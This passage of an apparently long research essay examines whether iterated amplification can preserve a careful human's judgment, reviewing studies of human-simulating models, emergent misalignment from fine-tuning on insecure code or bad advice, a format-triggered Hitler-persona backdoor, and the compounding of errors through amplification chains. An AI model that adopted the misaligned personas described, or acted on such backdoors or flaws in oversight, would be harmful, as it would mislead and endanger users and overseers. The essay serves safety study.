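Amplification can also supply what Cohen and Hutter's planning routine lacked. H's question gives the routine a goal, and H's description of the situation specifies the available actions. If H finds the resulting plan convincing, H may carry it out.

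Christiano's main safeguard, a smarter overseer that inspects each new model, becomes less reliable too. The overseer for A1 is H working with copies of A0. If developers train A1 from the same pretrained network as A0, both models may have the same hidden ability. H can use A0's hidden ability to check A1 only if H knows to ask for it, and A0's ordinary answers would not suggest that it exists.

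## How closely do current models reproduce people's judgments?

A0's ordinary answers can't show everything it can do, but researchers can measure how closely a model's answers match people's. Some test whether judges can tell a model from a person in conversation. Others build a model of one person and compare its answers with that person's, or train a model on records of psychology experiments and test how well it predicts people's choices.

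### Guessing who is human

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and tries to work out who is human. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finland in which judges were right in 47 percent of 36 games, wrong in 44 percent and undecided in the rest. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make the model easier to identify. Because the sample is small, with 17 of 33 definite verdicts correct, the judges' true success rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 68 percent.

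An earlier American test provides stronger evidence. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 people and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, a judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when it was prompted to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without that persona, they picked it only 36 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

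A perfect imitation would win half its games. GPT-4.5 won 73 percent, so it must have differed noticeably from the human players in a way that judges took as a sign of humanity. The persona doubled its win rate by changing how it came across, which seems to be mostly what the test measures. Judges made small talk in 61 percent of games, and the reasons they gave for their verdicts were most often about style, such as a typing error. Their verdicts tended to be more accurate when they relied on a partner not knowing something that any AI should know.

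A0 has to pass for H in particular, which is harder than passing for a person in general. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that impersonates one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages. The judges, 20 friends and colleagues, discussed problems such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The rules barred personal questions that would have immediately revealed who was real. When the system competed against the real author, judges picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds. When it competed against a friend who was also impersonating the author, they picked the system in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and the first is compatible with judges being right anywhere from 43 to 82 percent of the time.

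Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a related test in which current methods were far better at fooling strangers than acquaintances. Further training better captured a person's everyday chat style, while looking up their old messages better captured their opinions. A copy can therefore sound like H without agreeing with H, and a ten-minute conversation about an elephant won't show whether it agrees.

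### Answering as a particular person

A closer test of judgment is to compare a model's answers with the person's own. In the best-known study of this kind, which began in 2024, an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, then gave a model each person's interview and asked it to answer as that person. A revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. The main test was 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. Participants answered these questions twice, two weeks apart, which shows how consistent their own answers are.

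| Source of the predicted answers | Agreement with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample, every time | 59.3% |
| Claude, given demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, given the same material | 75.2% |
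| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

People often report such results as a fraction of the person's own consistency. On that measure, Claude with all the material scores 72.8 / 79.5, or about 92 percent, while giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75 percent. Claude therefore covered about two thirds of the distance between the most common answer and the person's own consistency, which is more informative than the 92 percent because it accounts for how well the most common answer does.

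Some of this success came from finding answers already in the material. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but the interviews still contained explicit answers to about one question in ten and enough evidence to infer the answers to about four in ten. For the other half, the model had to rely on its general knowledge of people.

The results were much worse for five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share, that participants played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's average error was 0.29 with the interview and surveys and 0.27 with demographic facts alone, so the extra information didn't help. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices shifted by 0.21 between sessions. The simulated players' choices were closer than real players' choices to those that would earn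 the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act when something is at stake. This matters for A0 because H's written advice could have the same limitation.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test with mostly new questions. They built "digital twins" of people by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and other matters. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and compared the twins' predictions with 164 outcomes. On a seven-point scale, the twins' average error would be about 1.5 points, compared with about 1.6 for the same model with no personal information and about 2.2 for random answers.

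The twins captured the differences between people somewhat better than demographic facts alone did, with an average correlation with the humans of 0.20 compared with 0.15. A correlation of 1 would mean that they captured the differences perfectly, and 0 that they captured none. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the humans' did. On average, a twin's answers were closer to the generic model's than to those of the person it was supposed to copy.

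Peng and colleagues also found that the twins had more knowledge and reasoned better than the people they copied. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly, even when those people didn't. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep whichever option is already selected, in a classic experiment that was probably in the model's training data, but not in a newly designed one. Tests based on famous experiments may therefore overstate how closely a copy matches a person, and H's sub-questions will rarely resemble those experiments.

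Park and colleagues' later results are more encouraging about averages. When given all the material, Claude agreed with the person 73 percent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 percent of the time, so its answers had moved towards the individual's. They still varied too little, with a spread 87 percent as large as the participants', up from 70 percent when Claude had only demographic facts. The better model, the interviews and the more familiar survey questions may each explain part of the improvement. Peng and colleagues tried several newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on their own tasks, and none beat GPT-4.1 overall.

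### Predicting choices in experiments

Survey studies usually have at most a few hundred answers per person, while psychology experiments provide millions of recorded choices, though from many different people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) collected about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants and scored language models by how much probability each gave to what a participant did. Models that had only been pretrained nearly always scored higher than versions trained further to follow instructions or reason.

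This gap is small but growing. It averaged 0.02 standard deviations for the second generation of Qwen, a family of open models, and 0.16 for version 3.5. It was largest in reasoning and language tasks, perhaps because later training replaces human biases with correct answers. Developers might be happy to lose H's biases, but this kind of score doesn't distinguish losing those biases from losing H's caution. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details made almost no difference to its predictions of what that person would do.

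Training a model on people's choices can make it better at predicting them. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by training Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments. Centaur typically gave about 64 percent probability to the next choice of a person whose data was not used in training. Llama without this training gave about 56 percent, and specialised psychological models about 57 percent. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments left out of its training, including one on logical reasoning and one on moral decisions.

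Critics soon questioned what Centaur had learned. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) describes a test on four tasks in which researchers replaced the real instructions with an order to output the letter J every time. A person following the order would have typed J, but Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did on every task. It did worse than with the real instructions, so it doesn't ignore them completely, but it also seems to rely on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as whether someone tends to repeat the last one.

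*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reaches a similar conclusion. When researchers removed the history of earlier choices, Centaur did worse than the specialised models on some tasks. In iterated amplification, a copy of A0 receives a fresh sub-question without a list of H's recent decisions. A model that depends on such a list could do well in testing but be much less accurate in use.

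Predicting someone's next choice also differs from acting in their place. Suppose a person picks the left-hand slot machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks the right-hand one 50 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice gets 98 of the 99 later choices right, but if it plays by itself, it never switches machines.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on a game much like this one. When Centaur played alone, with its own choices fed back to it, in some runs it never switched after the payouts reversed. Llama without Centaur's extra training predicted people's individual choices less well but adapted more convincingly. Centaur also made far more errors than people on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning.

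In another game, people explore more when they have more turns left, and Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't reproduce this pattern. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, where Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, also playing alone, earned about as many points as people in the same kind of game and explored about as much. The two groups used different statistics, so Centaur may have matched people's points and average exploration without exploring more when it had more turns left.

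Although Centaur was trained on ten million human choices, it sometimes exceeds the people it imitates. Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that it remembers more digits and responds faster than people can. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such implausible behaviour to the model's lack of basic human cognitive limits.

### From survey answers to H's judgment

These studies mostly measure survey answers, small talk and short laboratory tasks, and their participants are ordinary volunteers. None of them tests whether a model copies one chosen, careful person's judgment on hard questions, including when to refuse and when to ask for help. They also don't test whether the model would assess a more capable AI system as that person would.

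This leaves a gap in the case for A0, and the errors that researchers have found make the gap more worrying. Developers choose H for being unusually careful, so a copy that drifts towards the average person loses the carefulness they wanted. Suppose H would stop and ask on 30 of every 100 questions, and most people would do so on 10. A copy halfway between them would stop on 20. If H would also have stopped on all 20, the copy makes the same decision as H on 90 percent of the questions, but it goes ahead in a third of the cases where H would have stopped.

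In Park and colleagues' study, participants changed about 20 percent of their answers within two weeks, and the best simulation with Claude differed from them on about 27 percent. People's inconsistency doesn't excuse the model's errors, because people may waver in either direction. If a model leans towards the average, every copy will usually lean the same way, so the copies share the error.

Developers of a real chain could probably do better than these studies. They could collect thousands of H's answers instead of a two-hour interview, and choose questions like those used in the chain. The smaller model in Park and colleagues' study gained about six percentage points from training on other people's answers to the target questions, though it gave the same answer for nearly everyone in the economic games.

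They would still need to measure the rare decisions. If H spends an hour on each question, answering 1,000 test questions twice, the second time to measure H's own consistency, takes 2,000 hours, a full working year. If H refuses to answer 3 percent of the questions, the test contains only 30 refusals. Even if a copy refused in all 30 cases, the test could not rule out that it would miss up to about one in ten of H's refusals on similar questions.

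## What does an imitator do where it has no human example to follow?

Testing a copy on H's refusals shows only how it handles questions like those in the test. Even if the copy matches all of H's recorded answers, they don't determine what it will do on other kinds of question.

### Many rules fit the same answers

Suppose there are only 30 possible questions, each with a yes or no answer, and H has answered 20 of them. A rule that agrees with H on those 20 can answer the other ten in any way, so the number of rules that fit is

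$$2^{30-20} = 1{,}024$$

One of these rules is H's own, but the recorded answers don't distinguish it from the other 1,023. A real chain has far more possible questions than anyone could list, so vastly more rules fit its recorded answers.

Training still ends with one rule, which depends on the design of the network, what it learned earlier, the order of the examples and when the developers stop training. Networks tend to learn rules that are simple for them, and this often works well because many human rules are fairly simple too. But none of these influences is a fact about H, so a network may extend H's answers in a way that no person would. People can also behave badly in strange situations, but other people have some experience of how they do so.

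### Insecure code and harmful advice

The best-known example comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, by training it a little further on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for help with Python code and their answers. Every answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for, and none mentioned it.

The fine-tuned model then misbehaved on questions that had nothing to do with code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned on eight questions that the team had selected for showing interesting behaviour. The fairer estimate is the 6 percent rate on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out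 that such a model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so it hasn't simply lost its safety training.

The team also trained models on two control datasets, and neither made the model broadly misaligned. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on the teaching version still write insecure code about as often as those trained on insecure code without a legitimate purpose. So learning to write insecure code isn't enough to cause broad misalignment, and what the answers suggest about whoever wrote them also matters.

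Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. For each model, they compared how versions trained on insecure and secure code completed 240 sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The large model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described tracking the person down with a gun.

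GPT-4o's misalignment on this test rose by 13 percentage points. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both of two training runs. Three others did so in only one run, and seven did so in neither. The effect was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93 percent of its skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40. Its answers to the other prompts weren't yet detectably worse at that step, but they became much worse later. Two versions of the same model can therefore match the training examples almost equally well and behave very differently on other prompts.

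Stopping training early avoided the problem in five of the seven runs with misaligned open models, while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill. This would be riskier for A0, because the last few percent of fidelity to H might include H's rare refusals.

Training data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment, including in smaller models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Bad advice in any of them caused more misalignment than insecure code, while good advice in the same subjects caused none. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank. Wang and colleagues also cite work in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 percent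 of the time.

The teaching control seems to separate the two cases clearly only in some models. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on both kinds of insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on the ordinary kind, and 4.5 to 8 percent of the time after training on the teaching kind.

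What a model learned before fine-tuning matters too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. None of the training schedules they tried clearly improved behaviour at the same training loss. This suggests that the starting model can strongly favour one way of extending the examples.

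### Old bird names and a dictator's biography

Harmless training examples can also have unexpected effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. A person who learned the same names from an old bird guide would still know what year it was.

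They also trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. All 90 asked for the answer in the same unusual format, and the training set also included 3,000 ordinary examples. The model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a prompt asked for the unusual format, it took on Hitler's identity and became broadly misaligned. In a later test by Dubiński and colleagues, models trained this way gave their name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when asked to answer in that format.

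Dubiński and colleagues then tried to prevent this by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts, to give the odd answers a harmless explanation. They trained ten models from the same starting model and examples, changing only the random numbers used during training. Without any instruction at test time, most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never did and others did up to 90 percent of the time. How each model responded to a new instruction therefore depended on chance during training.

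### Guessing who wrote the answers

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. A pretrained language model can imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. Each new training example is evidence about what this character is like. Someone who slips security flaws into other people's programs is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on examples of this makes the assistant more malicious in general.

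In an idealised version, the model compares two characters, a careful assistant c and a saboteur s, by how well each explains the data:

$$\frac{P(s \mid \text{data})}{P(c \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(s)}{P(c)} \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, s)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, c)}$$

Here $x_i$ is a request and $y_i$ the answer in the training set. Suppose the careful assistant starts out a million times more likely, but the saboteur is ten times more likely to write each insecure program. After six examples the two are equally likely, and after twelve the saboteur is a million times more likely. If users instead ask for insecure code to teach a class, both characters would write it, so each ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. This calculation only roughly resembles real training, but it shows why the same code can have such different effects.

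If this explanation is right, an imitator generalizes as if it were guessing what sort of person wrote the answers. H doesn't do this, and wouldn't conclude from carelessly writing some insecure code that H must be malicious. The guess will often be good, but where it's wrong, the imitator can depart from H in a large and coherent way.

Some direct evidence supports this account. Wang and colleagues used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into about two million features, and looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment was one they call "toxic persona". In samples of ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Boosting it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced misalignment.

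Nadaf had a model read identical answers twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once after the same speaker was described as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity gave a small set of directions that seemed to encode who was speaking. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45 percent of the time. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was fine-tuned on, so the experiment doesn't show that developers could teach a model something narrow while preventing the broader misalignment.

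It is less clear where the characters come from. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activates such features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. Plausibly, a model learns what its own character is like mainly from answers it has to give in that role. A0 would be trained on such answers.

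Nadaf describes another possible explanation, in which training changes some internal directions because they help with the narrow task, and those directions happen to control other behaviour too. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that training on harmful data also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. These explanations can all be partly true. The damage explanation gives developers less reason for hope, because a model that confuses its characters may not stay in a good one.

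### From these experiments to A0

Nearly all of these experiments fine-tuned models that companies had already turned into assistants, so they provide little evidence about a model that has only learned to predict text. Schreiber and Goldstein included models without assistant training, and two of them, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, became misaligned in one run out of two. But these models had also been fine-tuned on insecure code. An A0 that starts as a pretrained language model and then learns from H's answers would be fine-tuned too, so the experiments are relevant to it, although H's answers would be much better than the experiments' training data.

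Training A0 on thousands of careful answers from H might lead it to act carefully on questions H never saw, because those answers would be strong evidence for a careful character. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and removed nearly all the measured misalignment by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, although it had nothing to do with code.

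A few mistakes by H probably wouldn't reverse this. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, mild misalignment appeared once about a quarter of the health answers or three quarters of the code answers were incorrect. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active when only 5 percent were incorrect. They also found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps of training on harmless human-written data. They treat this result as preliminary, but it is awkward for a scheme that begins by training on human answers.

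H's mistakes may also be concentrated in one subject. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. It behaved normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Similarly, an H who is careful about everything except one letting agency could produce an A0 whose faults appear only when a question resembles the biased examples.

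Milder faults may spread more easily than dramatic ones. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to show a character trait in one subject and tested them in others, such as health and careers. Agreeing too readily and confidently making things up carried over more strongly than malice did. A kind and helpful H could plausibly agree too readily, but this would be a bad flaw in a helper whose job is to tell H unwelcome facts.

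The spread of a trait can at least be fairly regular. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often models showed a trained trait in the subject they were trained on and in other subjects, across five models and many training settings. A simple curve fitted the relationship closely in 16 of 20 cases. Developers might use such curves to estimate how a trait of H will spread, but they would first have to know about the trait and have some test questions in the other subjects.

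### What the person would have learned by next year

Inputs can also become unfamiliar because time passes. The records contain what H thinks after an hour on a question, but not what H would think after six months. This case underlies the dispute between Byrnes and Wyeth over whether a copy of a person could learn as the person does.

Byrnes starts from the fact that after training, developers normally freeze a language model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. A person's brain keeps changing over months of study, and a frozen model imitating that person has to reproduce the result of those changes using only the text it has been given so far.

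In the comments on his 2026 post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes proposes training a language model on text that contains no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read and asking it hard questions that go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail, because to produce each new word it has to make sense of the books again with unchanged weights, in a limited number of steps, and it can't understand eigenvectors before it understands matrices. A human student would find the same pages easier after a few weeks.

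One commenter replied that the model could write itself notes. A clear explanation of matrices, written early, could help it understand eigenvectors later, so its understanding could build up in the text. Byrnes answered that the notes are only more textbook material, which the model still has to read without having learned the subject. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning, but thought that reinforcement learning could teach them to write notes that work. That might be true, but the ability would then come from a reward and not from imitating a person.

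Byrnes sees a dilemma for the safety argument. A pure imitator can't learn over months, so it's too weak for the job. If developers add a further learning process, the system is only partly an imitator, and Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer covers it. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man player that first learns from people who are nice to the ghosts, then improves its score by reinforcement learning. It would quickly stop being nice to them.

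Wyeth would keep imitation as the only objective. He imagines better algorithms that train a system to imitate a person over much longer periods, so that it also copies how the person's skills and opinions develop. In use, the system would update itself with a way of learning that it had acquired from the person. Byrnes accepts that this could work in principle if developers already had a family of learning algorithms that included the human one, and only had to find the right member. But he asks why, in that case, they wouldn't simply run a million fast copies of one person and have them work on AI safety.

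One of Wyeth's reasons was that it may be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years. Nobody has lived that long, so it isn't even clear what a correct imitation would be, and no amount of data collection could supply a human example.

Byrnes's AlphaZero example could be run as a real experiment. Researchers would freeze the second network, trained on AlphaZero's progress up to a chess rating of 2500, and let it try to continue the improvement. If it reached 3500, Byrnes would be wrong. If it stayed near 2500, the result would fit both men's views, because Wyeth also thinks that current imitation learning would fail. He expects only future methods to succeed, and only with a simulated chessboard and about as many practice games as AlphaZero needs.

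A test of their actual disagreement would therefore let the second network change its weights while it plays, but only with an updating method it had learned by imitating AlphaZero's progress. The researchers couldn't add a reward for winning. If the network reached 3500 this way, it would show that imitation can pass on a way of learning as well as a level of skill. If good attempts kept failing, but the same network improved as soon as researchers rewarded it for winning, that would be strong evidence for Byrnes's view.

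Gwern Branwen has sketched how a language model might improve at Go. It would write out positions with its estimate of who is winning, look a few moves ahead, correct the estimates and train itself to predict the corrected versions. Byrnes didn't dispute that this could work, but he counts it as another learning process on top of imitation. So the two sides also need to agree on what counts as imitation before they run the test.

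The dispute matters less for A0 than for Wyeth's plan, because A0 copies only an hour of work at a time. Byrnes thinks a model can use the text in front of it to capture how people work things out over seconds. But the chain would then have to replace months of study with a tree of short tasks, and Yudkowsky doubts this can work for a subject that takes longer than a day to learn.

To train a model that also learns as H does, developers would need examples of people learning over long periods, and these would have to record the people's values as well as their skills. If each example covered six months, 1,000 of them would take 500 years of human work.

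## Do errors in the first model grow or shrink up the chain?

Even a carefully trained A0 will sometimes be wrong, and A1 learns from answers that H assembled from A0's answers. A small fault in A0 could spread to every later model, or H and the helpers could gradually remove it. The outcome depends largely on whether A0's copies make mistakes on the same questions or different ones.

### Ten sub-answers

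Suppose H splits every question into ten sub-questions and gives each one to a copy of the current model. One wrong sub-answer is enough to spoil the result, and H never notices it. H makes no mistakes, distillation is perfect, and an error in one sub-answer doesn't make an error in another more likely. If $e_n$ is the share of questions that $A_n$ gets wrong, then

$$e_{n+1} = 1-(1-e_n)^{10}$$

If A0 is wrong 1 percent of the time, A1 is wrong 9.6 percent of the time, A2 is wrong 63 percent of the time, and A3 is almost always wrong. As long as the error rate is small, each round multiplies it by about ten. Christiano warned of this kind of growth in 2017, when he wrote that the chance of failure might rise exponentially through the induction.

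Errors grow much faster in a tree of helpers than in the commenter's calculation from the discussion with Armstrong, where a property with a 99.9 percent chance of surviving each step had about a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The commenter counted one possible failure per model, but in the tree every sub-answer can be wrong. If A0 is right 99.9 percent of the time, A3 is right only about 37 percent of the time, because each of its answers depends on 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 answers from A0.

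### Three tries at each sub-question

Now suppose three copies try each sub-question and H uses the majority answer. The sub-questions have yes-or-no answers, and the three tries go wrong independently. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are, which has probability

$$m = 3e_n^2(1-e_n) + e_n^3$$

If $m$ replaces $e_n$ in the earlier formula, an error rate of 1 percent in A0 becomes 0.3 percent in A1 and 0.03 percent in A2. Each answer then takes 30 calls to the model instead of ten.

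Voting can't rescue every starting point. When errors are rare, $m$ is about $3e_n^2$, so ten sub-answers give an error rate of about $30e_n^2$. This is smaller than $e_n$ only if

$$e_n < \tfrac{1}{30} \approx 3.3\%$$

Under the exact formula, the threshold is about 3.5 percent. If A0 is wrong 4 percent of the time, the error rate rises slowly at first but reaches 77 percent at A5. Five tries at each sub-question would raise the threshold to about 11 percent.

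Distillation also adds mistakes of its own. If it adds a fresh error rate d in each round, then for small errors

$$e_{n+1} \approx 30e_n^2 + d$$

With d at 0.2 percent, an error rate that starts at 1 percent falls to 0.5 percent, then 0.27 percent, and settles at about 0.21 percent. It would settle at the same level if A0 were wrong only 0.1 percent of the time, so A0's error rate soon stops mattering.

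The error rate can settle only if $e = 30e^2 + d$ has a solution, which requires d to be at most 1/120, or about 0.8 percent. With d at 1 percent, developers who tested the first five models in the same chain would see only a slow rise. The error rate reaches 2 percent after five rounds and 3.7 percent after ten, but after fourteen rounds the model is wrong more than half the time.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

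These results depend on independence. Suppose instead that all of A0's copies fail together on 0.5 percent of questions, and that voting removes every other error. Three tries then give the same wrong answer three times. If A1's errors are also common to all its copies, the rate grows just as it did without voting:

| | A0 | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try per sub-question | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
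| Majority of three, independent errors | 1% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Majority of three, shared errors | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |

Voting can't correct errors that all copies of A0 share, however rare they are. Even if only one question in a million makes every copy fail, the error rate reaches 63 percent after six rounds, because each answer then depends on a million answers from A0.

An average error rate doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. A model that is wrong 1 percent of the time may have a 1 percent chance of failing on every question, or it may always fail on the same 1 percent of questions. Identical copies of a model can disagree only if there is some randomness in how they answer. If developers set the temperature close to zero, the copies will share nearly all of A0's errors. Voting can even make errors more likely. When each copy gets a question wrong 60 percent of the time,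 a majority of three gets it wrong 65 percent of the time.

Distillation can also turn chance errors into shared ones. Suppose the amplified system gets a question wrong by chance, and developers train A1 on that answer. If A1 memorises it, every copy of A1 will repeat the mistake.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) suggests a partial remedy for a similar problem, in which a strong model trained on a weak model's answers tends to inherit its errors. Researchers ask the weak model each question several times, then drop the training examples on which it seems unsure or give them less weight. This should remove many chance errors, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will look reliable. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a set of personal notes, similarly concludes that the main difficulty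 with checks by language models is making their errors independent enough.

The table also assumes that the ten sub-questions run into A0's weak spot independently, but they may not, because ten questions about one building are much alike. If they all succeed or fail together, the error rate stays at 0.5 percent instead of growing. But when an answer is wrong, all ten sub-answers support it, so H has no disagreement to investigate.

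### Voting when there are many good answers

Advice about flats doesn't come as a yes or no, so counting identical answers won't work. Christiano's proposal for such cases is **reliability amplification**, which means combining copies of an agent that usually behaves well into a group that behaves well more often. He described it in 2016 using an agent that is benign with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε:

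1. Sample three copies of the agent.
2. Let them talk for a while, then have each propose an action.
3. Ask each copy which of the three proposals it approves of.
4. Take the proposal with the most approvals, choosing at random if there is a tie.

The chance of getting two or more adversaries is about 3ε², which is usually small enough to ignore. The chance of getting exactly one is about 3ε. If the group then chose at random, the adversary's proposal would win a third of the time and the failure rate would still be ε. The procedure therefore helps only if the two benign copies can recognise a bad proposal better than chance. If q is the chance that a lone adversary's proposal wins, then

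$$\text{failure rate} \approx 3\varepsilon q + 3\varepsilon^2$$

With ε at 1 percent and q at one in ten, the failure rate falls to 0.33 percent, but combining ten such answers raises it to about 3.3 percent, higher than at the start. To keep the rate from rising when each question has ten sub-answers, the group would have to choose the adversary's proposal less than about once in 30 times, or go through more rounds of voting.

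Voting also costs ability, because the copies spend time arguing that they could have spent on the problem. Suppose one round of voting makes failures R times rarer and lowers ability by Δ, while one round of amplification makes failures R′ times more common and raises ability by Δ′. Christiano's condition for overall progress is

$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}$$

If R is 3 and R′ is 10, it takes about 2.1 rounds of voting to undo the damage from one round of amplification, so amplification has to add more than 2.1 times as much ability as a round of voting loses. Christiano thought it plausible that some method would meet this condition, but he wasn't sure.

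Ordinary fault-tolerant computing is easier because correct computations should all give the same result. In Christiano's example, an agent chooses at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies with different good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1 percent. Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness either, since wrong answers can easily match by chance when a question has only a few possible answers. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) presents a model of voting that distinguishes agreement from correctness.

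Long tasks add another difficulty. Three copies may each have a good plan for finding the family a flat, but if the group takes the first step of one plan, only the copy that proposed it may know what to do next. The group then depends on that copy alone. Christiano proposes that the copies agree on a plan any of them could continue.

Developers who distil by reward instead of imitation get some reliability without a vote. If an overseer rates actions from 0 to 1 and fails 1 percent of the time, the failures change an action's average reward by at most 0.01, so a model that maximises reward will still avoid actions that the overseer usually rates very badly. But the developers lose whatever safety imitation gave them.

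### Breaking an attack into pieces

To address failures that all the copies share, Christiano proposes **security amplification**, which means combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. In *universality and security amplification*, he supposes that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Other copies of him could outvote a copy in that mood. But if a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the group, it would also persuade every other copy that saw it.

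He calls such a message an attack, even if nobody designed it to do harm. His idea is to let no single copy see the whole of a complicated question:

1. The group breaks the question into simpler pieces.
2. It breaks those into still simpler pieces, until it reaches basic questions that it can't simplify further.
3. Individual copies answer the basic questions, and other copies combine the answers without reading the original message in full.

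If every basic question is too simple to contain an attack, an attacker has to find an attack that works on the whole group. Developers could then make the simplest successful attack even more complicated by building a group out of such groups.

Christiano suggests a way to measure complexity, which he doesn't expect to be the right one in the end. Imagine a well-meaning person thinking up questions at random. If μ(Q) is the probability of getting question Q, its complexity in bits is

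$$k(Q) = -\log_2 \mu(Q)$$

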